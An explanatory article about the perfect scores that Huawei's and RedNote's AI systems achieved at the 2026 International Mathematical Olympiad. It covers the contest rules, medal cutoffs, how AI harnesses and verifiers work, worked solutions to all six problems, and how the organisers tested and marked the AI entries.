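# The perfect scores of Huawei's and RedNote's AI systems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

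## The contest and the two announcements

In July 2026, two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their AI systems had each scored 42 out of 42 on the problems of that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world championship of mathematics for school students. Huawei makes phones and network equipment. Its entry was named after Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese), the assistant on its phones, tablets and other devices. Xiaohongshu runs a social network similar to Instagram. Its entry was dots-note-3.0, a model it developed itself.

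The contest closed in Shanghai on Monday 20 July, and the news came out over the next two days. Huawei's announcement was online by 22:33 on Tuesday on the news portal China.com (中华网), under the title *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026). It states that a "Celia AI competition agent" took part at the special invitation of the IMO and won gold with full marks after two days of competition and strict review. It presents the result as progress in modelling complex problems, long chains of reasoning, tool use and verification. It also quotes a congratulation from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, that Huawei's solutions "have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". ITBear's *华为小艺斩获IMO2026满分金牌 彰显AI在复杂数学求解领域新突破* (2026) reported that the account of Huawei's device cloud service also announced the score on Wednesday 22 July.

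The technology outlet QbitAI had published RedNote's score by 10:06 that Wednesday, in *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026) on the portal NetEase (网易). A day later, the news agency AFP quoted a statement in which RedNote said it was delighted because "achieving a perfect score at the IMO is extremely challenging", and until then "no large language model had ever achieved a perfect score" under the official marking. The company added that this was its first entry, that it had submitted the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading, and that the rules had forbidden any human help during the test.

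### How the olympiad works

The first IMO took place in Romania in 1959, and the contest has been held every year since, except in 1980. A country may send up to six students. They must be under 20 and not yet in higher education, according to a summary of the rules by HSBC (2026), the contest's main sponsor that year. The students sit two 4.5-hour sessions on consecutive days, with three problems in each. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory (the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement). They do not require calculus. The organisers keep the problems secret until the exam, so neither a student nor an AI model can have practised on them.

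Each problem is scored from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42 points. A correct answer alone earns little. The student has to write a proof, which reasons from the problem's assumptions to the conclusion in steps that a reader can check. Chen (2026) explains in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that, unlike in exams that grade only the final result, a student at the IMO loses points for a logical error or a forgotten condition even when the answer is right. Markers also give partial credit for real progress on a problem. In 2026, for example, Ruilin Wang of the United States scored 4 on Problem 3 and 7 on each of the others, finishing ninth with 39 points.

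Medal cutoffs change from year to year. The Jury, which consists mainly of the national team leaders, sets them once the scores are in. Under the regulation quoted in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), gold, silver and bronze medals must be in a ratio of roughly 1 : 2 : 3, and no more than half of the contestants may receive medals unless at least two thirds of the Jury approve a larger number. In 2015 the Jury began to debate and vote using charts that show how many medals each choice would produce but leave out the scores. This makes it harder for leaders to vote for cutoffs that suit their own students.

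The 2026 contest had 666 contestants, half of which is 333. Because 36 students tied on 16 points at the middle of the ranking, the Jury had to choose between awarding 313 medals and 349. It chose 349, which required the two-thirds majority. This was the fourth year in a row in which more than half of the contestants won a medal.

### What the students scored in 2026

The 2026 olympiad was the 67th, and the first in mainland China for 36 years. Its 666 contestants and 117 teams were both records, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), a report from the Mathematical Association of America, which organises the US team. The students sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the cutoffs, and Myers the number of medals:

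| Award | Points | Students | Share of contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 29 to 42 | 55 | 8% |
| Silver | 23 to 28 | 105 | 16% |
| Bronze | 16 to 22 | 189 | 28% |
| No medal | 0 to 15 | 317 | 48% |

The median score was 16. In the ranking that the IMO (2026) published, students with 16 points start at rank 314 and those with 15 at rank 350, so the two middle contestants, at 333 and 334, both had 16. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post by the maker of an AI coding tool, lists the human medians for Problems 1 to 6 as 7, 1, 0, 7, 2 and 0. (These add up to 17 rather than 16 because the medians of separate problems need not add up to the median total.) So the typical contestant, who had already got through a national selection, solved Problems 1 and 4 and made almost no headway on the rest.

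A student could win gold with far less than a perfect score. Kevin Wai of the United Kingdom did so with 29 points. He earned full marks on four problems, one point on Problem 6 and none on Problem 3. Seven students scored 42, which required six proofs with no deductions. Three of them, Leyan Deng, Che Liu and Bolun Zhang, were on the Chinese team, according to the IMO's results. Liam Reddy and Alexander Wang competed for the United States, Alex Chui competed for the United Kingdom, and the seventh came from another team. Only one other student scored 40 or 41.

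China came first with 232 points out of a possible 252. All six of its members got full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5, and the team lost 7 points on Problem 2, 7 on Problem 3 and 6 on Problem 6. The United States came second with 207.

The companies' systems are not included in this ranking. The companies use "gold" in their announcements to mean a score above the students' gold-medal cutoff. Because 29 points would have been enough for that, the systems' score of 42 is more informative than the "gold" label.

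### Models, harnesses and proofs

RedNote entered a large language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. It produces text in small pieces, computing each piece from everything that came before. Given a hard problem, a current model first writes a long chain of reasoning, in which it tries ideas, works through small cases and drops what fails, and then writes the proof.

At the olympiad such a model usually works inside a harness, which is software that prompts the model repeatedly, gives it tools, and stores and selects its attempts. Companies call the combination an agent. Huawei used that word for its entry, and RedNote's entry was an agent too. According to 网易, RedNote's model reasoned in ordinary language, ran Python programs along the way, and criticised its own arguments. A score of this kind reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model might do much worse with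 a single prompt and no tools.

A harness uses test-time compute, the computation that goes into solving a problem rather than training the model. More test-time compute allows longer reasoning and more attempts. Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much a company has used, because a company with enough processors can run a thousand attempts in parallel in the time that one takes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its systems took two to three days on the 2024 problems and that its 2025 model stayed within the students' 4.5 hours, but the shorter time doesn't show that the 2025 model used less compute.

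Making many attempts at a problem helps only if the harness can identify a correct one. If the answer is a number, the harness can pick the number that appears most often. This doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have hardly a line in common. Many systems therefore include a verifier, a model that judges whether a proof is correct and points out its gaps. The verifier can be the same model that writes the proofs, given different instructions. If it accepts a flawed proof, the system submits that proof to the markers.

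All this repetition takes a lot of computation, and the amount depends partly on the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text. 杨 (2026) reported in *小红书开源自研大模型dots3-note* that the preview of dots3-note that RedNote released in August 2026 has 280 billion parameters and activates 16 billion, or about 6%. Writing and checking hundreds of proofs therefore takes much less computation than it would if the model used all its parameters.

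That preview also has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. RedNote put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a licence that permits commercial use, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). Outsiders can therefore run their own tests, but the weights alone do not let them repeat the olympiad result, because a harness is separate software and the preview is a related model, not the one that scored 42.

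RedNote's system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, as the students do. Proofs can also be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one is missing. For example, an ordinary-language proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and note that their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even. A Lean proof has to declare that a and b are whole numbers, state what "even" means, and justify the step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) with a rule that Lean already accepts.

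Lean will not accept an olympiad proof with a gap in it, whereas a human marker can overlook one. But someone has to make sure the Lean version of a problem means the same as the original, and experts had to translate the problems for Google DeepMind's 2024 systems before the search for a proof could begin. A model that works in ordinary language can start from the exam paper itself, but its proofs are only as reliable as the people or models that check them.

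### In what sense the two scores came first

RedNote claimed a first for large language models under the IMO's official marking. The headline over Huawei's text on 中华网 said that an agent had solved the IMO problems with full marks for the first time in the world. Both claims hold up well against earlier years. Chen notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had the leading AI scores at the 2025 olympiad, with 35 points each.

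It is less clear which of the two companies holds the record, and some of the coverage decided too quickly. Chen's headline gives it to RedNote alone, and so does 网易. 网易 calls RedNote the first to receive full marks from the official graders and dots-note-3.0 the first Chinese model with an official gold-level result, although Huawei's text had already been online for more than eleven hours. The publication times show when each company's news reached the press, but not whose solutions the graders finished first. Since both systems had the same score on the same six problems, it seems fairest to treat the record as shared.

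AFP made the narrower claim that Huawei and RedNote were the first AI laboratories to announce their scores, and it expected others to follow. It also reported that four models from other developers scored 42 that week when Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave them the problems. Das ran that test outside the IMO, so it does not affect RedNote's claim about the official marking, but it makes it hard to treat either company's score as evidence of a lead over other developers.

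## The six problems and how they are solved

The six problems came from Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan, in that order, according to the official paper (IMO, 2026). Each day's problems run roughly from easier to harder, so Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. Evan Chen (2026) had written up solutions to all six in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* by 17 July, the day after the second session. He drew on his own work, the organisers' solutions and ideas from other solvers.

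The table below gives the median score on each problem, as reported by Cline, and the totals of five teams. The UK scores come from the British Mathematical Olympiad and the others from the IMO. Each team total is out of 42, because six students can earn 7 points each. The last column shows how many of the 30 students on these teams got full marks.

| Problem | Field | Median | China (1st) | United States (2nd) | United Kingdom (equal 8th) | Switzerland (38th) | 57th-placed team | Full marks among the 30 |
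|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | 7 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 39 | 28 |
| 2 | Geometry | 1 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 0 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | Geometry and combinatorics | 7 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 32 | 25 |
| 5 | Algebra | 2 | 42 | 38 | 41 | 29 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | Number theory | 0 | 36 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

These teams are stronger than the overall field, so the last column overstates how often students solved each problem. The 57th-placed team came within 3 points of China on Problem 1, but scored only 8 points on Problems 2, 3 and 6 together, compared with China's 106. Most of the AI systems that fell short of 42 also lost their marks on those three problems.

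### Problem 1: numbers on a blackboard

Problem 1 starts with 2026 whole numbers on a blackboard, all greater than 1 and not necessarily different. In each move, Confucius picks two numbers m and n that are both greater than 1. He replaces one with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and the other with lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n), where lcm(m, n) is their least common multiple. He continues for as long as he can. Students had to prove that (a) the moves always end, leaving exactly one number M greater than 1 on the board, and (b) M does not depend on which pairs he picks.

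For example, suppose the board starts with just 12 and 18. Their gcd is 6 and their lcm is 36, so the first move replaces them with 6 and 36/6 = 6. The gcd and lcm of 6 and 6 are both 6, so the second move replaces them with 6 and 6/6 = 1. Only one number above 1 remains, so Confucius cannot move again, and M = 6.

The product of the two new numbers shows why the moves must run out. It is lcm(m, n), which equals mn/gcd(m, n). If the gcd is greater than 1, the product of the whole board falls. If the gcd is 1, the new numbers are 1 and mn, so the product stays the same but the board has one fewer number above 1.

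Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol turned this observation into a proof in different ways. Fable 5 used a single counter, the number of prime factors on the board, counting repeats, plus the number of entries above 1. The board {12, 18} has six prime factors (2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 3) and two entries above 1, so its counter is 8. For {6, 6} the counter is 6, and for {6, 1} it is 3. Every move lowers the counter by at least 1, and the counter cannot go below 0, so the moves must eventually stop.

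GPT-5.6 Sol kept the two quantities separate, as a pair with the product of the numbers on the board first and the number of entries above 1 second. It compared pairs by the first item and, if those tied, by the second. In the example, the pair goes from (216, 2) to (36, 2) to (6, 1). Each move makes the pair smaller in this order, and no sequence of such pairs can decrease forever.

Both proofs are correct, but Fable 5's single counter requires an extra check that a fall in one part never comes with an equal rise in the other. This holds because a move never creates a new entry above 1. The pair does not need this check, because once the product has fallen, the number of entries above 1 no longer matters. The single counter does, however, show that Confucius can never make more moves than the counter's starting value. Evan Chen's solution uses the same two quantities as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

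When the moves run out, at most one number above 1 is left. Part (a) needs one more line, which is easy to forget, to show that the board cannot be all 1s. No move can produce such a board, because every move leaves a number above 1. If the gcd is 1, that number is mn. Otherwise, it is the gcd itself.

The solution to part (b) considers one prime p at a time. If p appears a times in the factorisation of m and b times in that of n, it appears min(a, b) times in their gcd and max(a, b) times in their lcm. Dividing the lcm by the gcd leaves p with exponent max(a, b) − min(a, b) = |a − b|. So a move replaces the exponents a and b with min(a, b) and |a − b|.

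This step leaves the gcd of the two exponents unchanged, because any number that divides both a and b also divides their difference, and any number that divides the smaller one and the difference also divides the larger one. The gcd of all 2026 exponents of p therefore stays the same at every step. At the end, every entry except M is 1 and has exponent 0. Since gcd(a, 0) = a, the gcd of the exponents is then the exponent of p in M. The starting board therefore determines the exponent of every prime in M, and so determines M itself.

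In the example, 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3². The exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and those of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have gcd 1, so M = 2 × 3 = 6. With three numbers, Confucius can choose which pair to start with, but for {6, 10, 15} both of the following orders give M = 30, the value given by the exponents. If he starts with 6 and 10, he gets {2, 15, 15}, then {2, 15, 1} and finally {1, 30, 1}. If he starts with 10 and 15, he gets {6, 5, 6}, then {6, 5, 1} and finally {1, 30, 1}. Chen describes the process as a version of Euclid's algorithm, which finds a gcd by repeated subtraction, with 2026 numbers instead of two.

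### Problem 2: two midpoints and a circle

In Problem 2, M and N are the midpoints of sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC. Point K lies inside triangles BMC and ABL, and point L lies inside triangles BNC and AKC. The angles satisfy ∠KBA = ∠ACL, ∠LBK = ∠LNC and ∠LCK = ∠BMK. Students had to prove that O, the centre of the circle through A, K and L, is equally far from M and N.

The solution that Evan Chen prints, which Andrew Gu and Kevin Sun showed him, begins by extending BK to meet AC at X and CL to meet AB at Y. Each of the three angle conditions then means that four points lie on one circle: B, Y, X and C; X, N, L and B; and Y, M, K and C.

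The rest of the proof uses only the power of a point. If a line through a point P cuts a circle at two points, the product of their distances from P, called the power of P, is the same for every such line. Chen gives the power a sign to cover points inside the circle as well as outside. With this sign, it equals PO² − r², where O is the centre of the circle and r is its radius. So M and N are equally far from O exactly when they have the same power with respect to the circle through A, K and L.

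The hard part is finding where that circle crosses the sides of the triangle. It passes through E, the midpoint of BY, and F, the midpoint of CX, neither of which the problem mentions. To show this, let K′ be the second point where the line BK meets the circle through Y, M, K and C. The power of B with respect to that circle gives BK · BK′ = BM · BY. Since BM is half of BA and BY is twice BE, the right-hand side equals BA · BE, so A, E, K and K′ lie on one circle. A similar calculation from X puts A, F, K and K′ on one circle. Both K and K′ therefore lie on the circle through A, E and F, and by symmetry so does L.

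The power of M is now MA · ME, and that of N is NA · NF. Since ME is half of AY and NF is half of AX, it remains to show that AM · AY = AN · AX. The power of A with respect to the circle through B, Y, X and C gives AB · AY = AC · AX, and halving both sides finishes the proof.

Students tended to solve this problem either completely or hardly at all. Of the 30 students in the table, 13 scored 7 and the other 17 all scored 3 or less. Chen Yang, of the winning Chinese team, scored 0 here and 7 on Problem 6. The scores probably split this way because the angle conditions are easy to translate into circles, but they don't bring a student close to proving OM = ON without E and F or some equally good idea.

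### Problem 3: dividing a stick

Liu Bang and Xiang Yu, named after two rivals for control of ancient China, want to divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks at most n points on it, and then Xiang marks at most n other points. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, with Liu going first. Each wants as much total length as possible. For each n, how much can Liu be sure of getting?

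The answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). This is 2/3 for n = 1, 4/7 for n = 2 and 8/15 for n = 3, and it approaches one half as n grows. Liu guarantees this value by marking the stick so that the segment lengths are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ.

The case n = 1 can be checked by hand. If Liu marks the middle, Xiang marks nothing and each player gets half. Suppose instead that Liu makes segments of 1/3 and 2/3. If Xiang marks nothing, Liu takes the 2/3. If Xiang cuts the long segment, the larger part is at least 1/3 and the smaller at most 1/3. Liu takes the larger part, Xiang takes the untouched 1/3, and Liu takes the smaller part, for 2/3 in all. If Xiang cuts the short segment, Liu takes the 2/3 first and later gets the smaller part of the short segment, for more than 2/3 in all.

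For general n, a solution first gets rid of the claiming phase. Both players do best by always taking the longest piece left. If the pieces in order of length are x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ and so on, Liu gets x₁ + x₃ + x₅ + … and beats Xiang by

G = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …

Liu's total is (1 + G)/2, so the problem reduces to finding the largest gap G that Liu can force. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines a language model with the proof checker Lean, and the system's solution starts with the same reduction.

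Two pieces of equal length cancel in G, so Xiang wants to cut the stick into matching pairs. Suppose the stick is 10 units long and Liu, with n = 2, has divided it into segments of 5, 3 and 2. Xiang cuts the 5 into 3 and 2. The pieces are then 3, 3, 2 and 2, and each player gets 5.

The example works because one segment is exactly as long as two others together. In general, Xiang looks for two groups of segments, with no segment in common, whose total lengths are as close as possible. He lays the groups side by side and cuts each one where the other has a joint, so that the pieces match except for a leftover at one end. He then cuts each segment outside the two groups in half. The halves and matching pieces cancel, so G is at most the difference between the two groups' total lengths.

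If the two groups contain s and t segments, the matching takes at most s + t − 1 marks. Halving each of the other n + 1 − s − t segments takes one mark, so Xiang never needs more than n marks. Evan Chen points out that Xiang can save one mark unless one of the groups is empty.

Xiang can always keep G at or below 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), so Liu cannot do better than the stated answer. Liu's n marks divide the stick into n + 1 segments, which form 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible groups, including the empty group and the whole stick. Each group has a total length between 0 and 1, so two of these 2ⁿ⁺¹ lengths must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang takes those two groups and removes any segments they share, which does not change the difference.

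**Liu's side.** It remains to show that the division 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ really guarantees this much. Rescale the stick so that the segments have lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ. The total is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and Liu needs at least 2ⁿ of it. Chen gives a short proof, which he calls tricky. It shows that after k turns Xiang has at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose this first fails on turn k. Then the piece Xiang took on that turn is longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Every piece that either player took earlier was at least as long, so all 2k pieces came from segments longer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are only k such segments, and their total length is exactly twice the claimed limit. Since Liu picks first in each round, Xiang has at most half of what the two have taken. That puts Xiang within the limit, which is a contradiction. There are at most 2n + 1 pieces, so Xiang gets at most n turns and finishes with at most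 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1. Liu gets the rest, which is at least 2ⁿ.

Chen also proves more generally that, however the stick is marked, G is never smaller than the smallest difference between two groups of segments with no segment in common. The proof starts by pairing the longest piece with the second longest, the third with the fourth, and so on. Chen then draws a dot for each of the n + 1 segments and, for each pair, a line between the two segments that its pieces came from. The last piece has no partner, so its segment is joined to one extra dot. This makes n + 2 dots and n + 1 lines, which is too few lines for every connected part to contain a loop.

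If a part has no loops, its dots can be sorted into two groups so that every line runs from one group to the other. The difference between the groups' total lengths is then a sum of the differences within pairs, each added or subtracted, so it cannot exceed G. Together with Xiang's strategy, this shows that for every opening, G under best play equals the smallest difference between two groups. For powers of 2, that difference is 1 on the rescaled stick.

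Problem 3 is hard partly because its two halves need different ideas, and partly because an attractive strategy for Xiang doesn't work. At each step of that strategy, he takes the two longest pieces, a and b, and either halves a or cuts a piece of length b off it. Chen says many people proposed some version of this, and he gives a counterexample in which a stick of length 31 is in segments of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. For this stick, every version leaves a gap above 1, while Xiang should be able to hold it to 1.

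The grouping strategy does far better on the same stick. The segments 6.42, 4.34 and 2.09 add up to 12.85, almost the same as the longest segment, 12.80. If Xiang cuts the longest segment to match them and halves the 5.35 segment, the gap is only 0.05. A player who looks only at the two longest pieces never finds this match, because the match skips the third-longest segment, 5.35. A proof built on the step-by-step strategy might look complete and pass every small test but still be wrong.

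Chen notes that one can prove Liu's half by induction on n, but only by proving the general result about all divisions. The statement about powers of 2 alone is too weak for the induction to work.

Partial marks were more common on this problem than on Problem 2. Five of the 30 students in the table scored 3 or 4, including three Americans who scored 4. The marking scheme is confidential, but proving one half would be a natural way to get such a score. Andrej Ševera, who competed for Switzerland, scored 7 on this problem and 0 on Problem 2, according to the IMO's results.

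According to QbitAI's headline on RedNote's result, a champion contestant called the model's solution to Problem 3 elegant. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's official entry got only one point on that problem.

### Problem 4: cutting a paper triangle

Problem 4 is also a game. Both players know an angle θ between 0° and 180°. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle of any shape. If it has an angle of exactly θ, Mulan wins. Otherwise she cuts the triangle in two, from a corner to a point on the opposite side, and Shan-Yu throws one part away. They repeat this with the remaining part. For which θ can Mulan be sure of winning?

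She can do so exactly when θ is 180° divided by a whole number n ≥ 2 (90°, 60°, 45°, 36° and so on).

The main idea is to look at multiples of θ. If the triangle has an angle of kθ, for some whole number k, Mulan can force a win. She cuts that angle into θ and (k − 1)θ, and Shan-Yu has to keep one of the two parts. If he keeps the part with (k − 1)θ, she repeats the process until the remaining triangle has an angle of θ.

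To reach a multiple of θ, Mulan first cuts along a height of the triangle, so whichever part Shan-Yu keeps is a right-angled triangle. If θ = 90°, she has already won. Otherwise, call the corner with the right angle A, and let B be a corner with an angle of at most 45°. Some multiple kθ is greater than 45° and at most 90°. She cuts from A to the point D on the opposite side BC where ∠ADC = kθ. The other angle at D is 180° − kθ, which equals (n − k)θ because 180° = nθ, so both parts have an angle that is a multiple of θ.

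For example, let θ = 60° and suppose the right-angled triangle has other angles of 20° and 70°. Mulan cuts from the right angle so that the two angles at D are 60° and 120°. If Shan-Yu keeps the part with 60°, she wins at once. If he keeps the part with 120°, she cuts that angle in half and wins on the next turn.

For any other θ, 180° is not a multiple of θ, and Shan-Yu can keep the game going forever. Call a triangle safe if none of its angles is a multiple of θ. Shan-Yu starts with a safe triangle, and Evan Chen shows that no cut can turn a safe triangle into two unsafe ones. Suppose a cut from A to D makes triangle ABD unsafe. The angle at B is not a multiple of θ, so ∠BAD or ∠ADB must be.

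The other part, ACD, keeps the safe angle at C. Its angle at D equals both ∠B + ∠BAD and 180° − ∠ADB, and its angle at A equals both ∠A − ∠BAD and ∠ADB − ∠C. Whether ∠BAD or ∠ADB is the multiple of θ, the angles at D and A are each the sum or difference of a multiple and a non-multiple, so neither is a multiple of θ. ACD is therefore safe, and Shan-Yu keeps it.

This was the easiest problem of the second day, though it was harder than Problem 1. On the 57th-placed team, three students got full marks, two lost a point or two, and one scored 0.

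### Problem 5: a function between two means

Problem 5 asks for every function f that takes positive real numbers to positive real numbers and satisfies, for all positive x and y,

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y)).

The left side is the quadratic mean of x and f(y), and the right side is their geometric mean. The average of any two positive numbers lies between their quadratic and geometric means, but the middle expression here is the average of f(x) and y instead of x and f(y).

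The functions that work are f(x) = x + c, where c is a constant and c ≥ 0. For these, f(x) + y = x + f(y), so the middle expression is the average of x and f(y) after all. (Evan Chen's notes of 17 July give the answer with c > 0, but f(x) = x clearly works too.)

To prove that there are no others, one chooses x and y so that the two outer means coincide. Put x = f(t) and y = t. Both means are then the mean of f(t) with itself, which is f(t), and the expression between them has to equal f(t) as well:

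(f(f(t)) + t)/2 = f(t).

So f(t) lies halfway between t and f(f(t)). Applying f repeatedly to t therefore gives the sequence t, t + d, t + 2d and so on, with a constant step d. The step cannot be negative, because the terms have to stay positive.

The rest of the proof shows that every starting number has the same step. Suppose that x has step A and y has step B, with 0 < A < B. Put a term of the first sequence and a term of the second into the right-hand inequality. After some rearranging, it says that

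(√(x + mA) − √(y + (n + 1)B))² ≥ B − A

for all positive whole numbers m and n. This is impossible. Both lists of square roots grow without limit, but the gaps between neighbouring entries shrink towards zero. Sooner or later an entry of one list comes as close as one likes to an entry of the other, and the left side drops below B − A.

The argument so far leaves out sequences with step 0, where f(t) = t, so it shows only that f(x) is either x or x + D, with the same D > 0 throughout. Some functions might still mix the two. Chen rules this out with the original inequalities, which imply that if f(x) = x + D and f(y) = y, then x and y are more than D apart. So if f shifts one number by D, it also shifts every number within D of it, then every number within D of those, and so on until it covers all positive numbers.

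A student who overlooks this case still has most of a solution. Five of the 30 students in the table scored 5 or 6 on this problem. They may have missed this case, though the scores alone don't show it.

Chen also outlines a calculus proof. It uses the halfway property to bound f(y) between two expressions that agree closely when y is near x. This shows that f has slope 1 everywhere, so f(x) = x + c, without a separate case.

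### Problem 6: a sequence with shared factors

Problem 6 concerns an infinite sequence of whole numbers. The first term, a₁, is any whole number greater than 1. Each later term is the smallest number that is larger than the term before it and has a common factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Students had to prove that the sequence repeats its pattern, meaning that there are positive whole numbers T and L such that moving T places along always adds L.

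Evan Chen's example starts from 15. The next term is 18, because 16 and 17 have no factor in common with 15. Then comes 20. The number 21 shares a 3 with 15 and with 18 but has nothing in common with 20, so the sequence skips it, and it goes on

15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 54, …

These are the numbers from 15 upwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15. The pattern repeats every 30, and each stretch of 30 contains eight terms, so T = 8 and L = 30. For instance, the ninth term is 45, which is 15 + 30, and the tenth is 48, which is 18 + 30.

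This pattern is not obvious, because each new term adds a condition that all later terms must meet, and a new term can bring in new primes. In the example, 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 brings in the prime 7. This makes no difference to later terms, because 18 is already in the sequence and its only prime factors are 2 and 3. Any number that shares a prime factor with 18 therefore also shares one with 42.

The proof generalizes this idea. A term is redundant if it is divisible by every prime factor of some earlier term. For example, 18 makes 42 redundant. Redundant terms exclude no additional numbers, so a number x ≥ a₁ is in the sequence exactly when it shares a prime factor with every smaller non-redundant term. If only finitely many primes appear in the non-redundant terms, a repeating pattern follows easily.

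The main step is to show, by induction, that any term divisible by a prime larger than a₁² is redundant. Suppose the claim holds for all terms before aₙ, and aₙ = pc, where p is a prime larger than a₁². The terms aₙ and a₁ share a prime factor q. Since q is at most a₁, it is not p, so it must divide c.

At least one of the numbers c, qc, q²c and so on is at least a₁ and smaller than aₙ. If c is at least a₁, it works, because it is smaller than pc. Otherwise, the first number in the list to reach a₁ works. Since q is at most a₁, that number is less than a₁², which is less than p and so less than aₙ.

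Let b be the number found in this way. Every non-redundant term before aₙ has a common factor with aₙ = pc. By assumption, p does not divide any of these terms, so the common factor must come from c. Since b is a multiple of c, it also has a common factor with each of these terms, which is enough to put b in the sequence. It comes before aₙ, and because q already divides c, all of b's prime factors are among those of aₙ. The term aₙ is therefore redundant.

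The rest of the proof is routine. Whether a number from a₁ upwards is in the sequence depends only on which primes up to a₁² divide it. Let L be the product of these primes. Adding L to a number does not change which of these primes divide it, so x is in the sequence exactly when x + L is. T is the number of terms among any L consecutive integers from a₁ upwards.

The L from this proof can be much larger than necessary. For a₁ = 15, it is the product of all primes up to 225, which has more than 80 digits, although 30 would work. The problem requires only some T and L that work, so the proof loses no marks for this. Chen remarks that a slightly more careful argument needs only the primes up to a₁, which for 15 reduces L to 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030.

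If a plausible proof has a gap, it is probably in the claim that only finitely many primes matter. One risky approach is to ignore the sizes of the numbers and treat each term only as a set of primes. Under the rule, a finite set then belongs to the collection exactly when it overlaps with every set already in it. The aim is to show that only finitely many of these sets are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller set in the collection.

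According to Chen, some of the coordinators, who officially mark the olympiad, tried to prove this version, which is false. A correct proof has to use the fact that the sequence takes numbers in increasing order. The argument above uses this fact where b turns out to be smaller than aₙ and so enters the sequence first.

Most scores on Problem 6 were either very high or very low. Of the 30 students in the table, ten scored 7, eleven scored 1 and nine scored 0. NVIDIA's entry received 1 point from the official graders. According to Moshkov and colleagues, the AI models that checked its proofs gave Problems 3 and 6 a combined score about two points higher than the graders did.

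## How AI entries were tested and marked

The most detailed account of how the organisers handled AI systems in 2026 is in a paper by Moshkov and colleagues for NVIDIA, the American chip maker whose entry got one point on Problem 6. RedNote also outlined the rules in its statement to AFP, and the two accounts agree wherever they overlap.

### The procedure in 2026

The companies got the problems only after the students had taken the exam, according to AFP. NVIDIA received them from the organisers in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use to write formulas, so its system could start from the official wording. The system worked in one session on each contest day, first on Problems 1 to 3 and then on Problems 4 to 6.

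AFP mentions a time limit but not its length. NVIDIA's system had 4.5 hours per session, the same as the students. The company left the system running after the deadline, and almost eight and a half hours into the search, the system found a better proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, later gave the proof 4 points out of 7. It came too late to count, so the official score for the problem stayed at 1.

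RedNote told AFP that the rules also banned human intervention during the test. Engineers could build a system and start it, but after that the software had to select which ideas to pursue and which proof to submit. NVIDIA's system chose its final proof by having its models score the remaining candidates. Suggesting a step to the model would clearly break such a rule, and choosing between two of its drafts or correcting a formula in one presumably would too.

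Giving the companies the problems late protects the students' exam, but a system with internet access could then find a solution online instead of working one out. Contestants and coaches start discussing an olympiad paper as soon as the session is over, and Evan Chen had solutions to all six problems by 17 July. NVIDIA's system had no internet access. When RedNote described the rules to AFP, it mentioned human help but not the internet. The risk was probably small if every company worked on the contest days, as NVIDIA did, because full solutions had little time to appear.

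When the time was up, the companies submitted their proofs to the organisers for marking. The coordinators for each problem mark students' scripts using the confidential scheme. They hear from the student's team leader, and they consult one another so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap. An AI entry has no national team leader. NVIDIA reported in its paper that official IMO graders marked all its proofs, but did not report whether anyone filled that role.

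The closing ceremony took place on the afternoon of Monday 20 July, according to 央视新闻's *中国队夺得国际数学奥林匹克团体第一，全员摘金* (2026). Huawei announced its score the next evening, so any release date the organisers had set was no later than that, unless Huawei ignored it. Marking was also quick, finishing within five days of the students' second paper.

The IMO's ranking covers only students, so a reader has to compile the list of AI entrants from the companies' own announcements. Huawei, RedNote and NVIDIA announced official scores of 42, 42 and 30. There may have been other entrants. Students' scores on each problem are public, including zeros, but a company can withhold a poor result, so the announced scores are probably better than those of the whole field.

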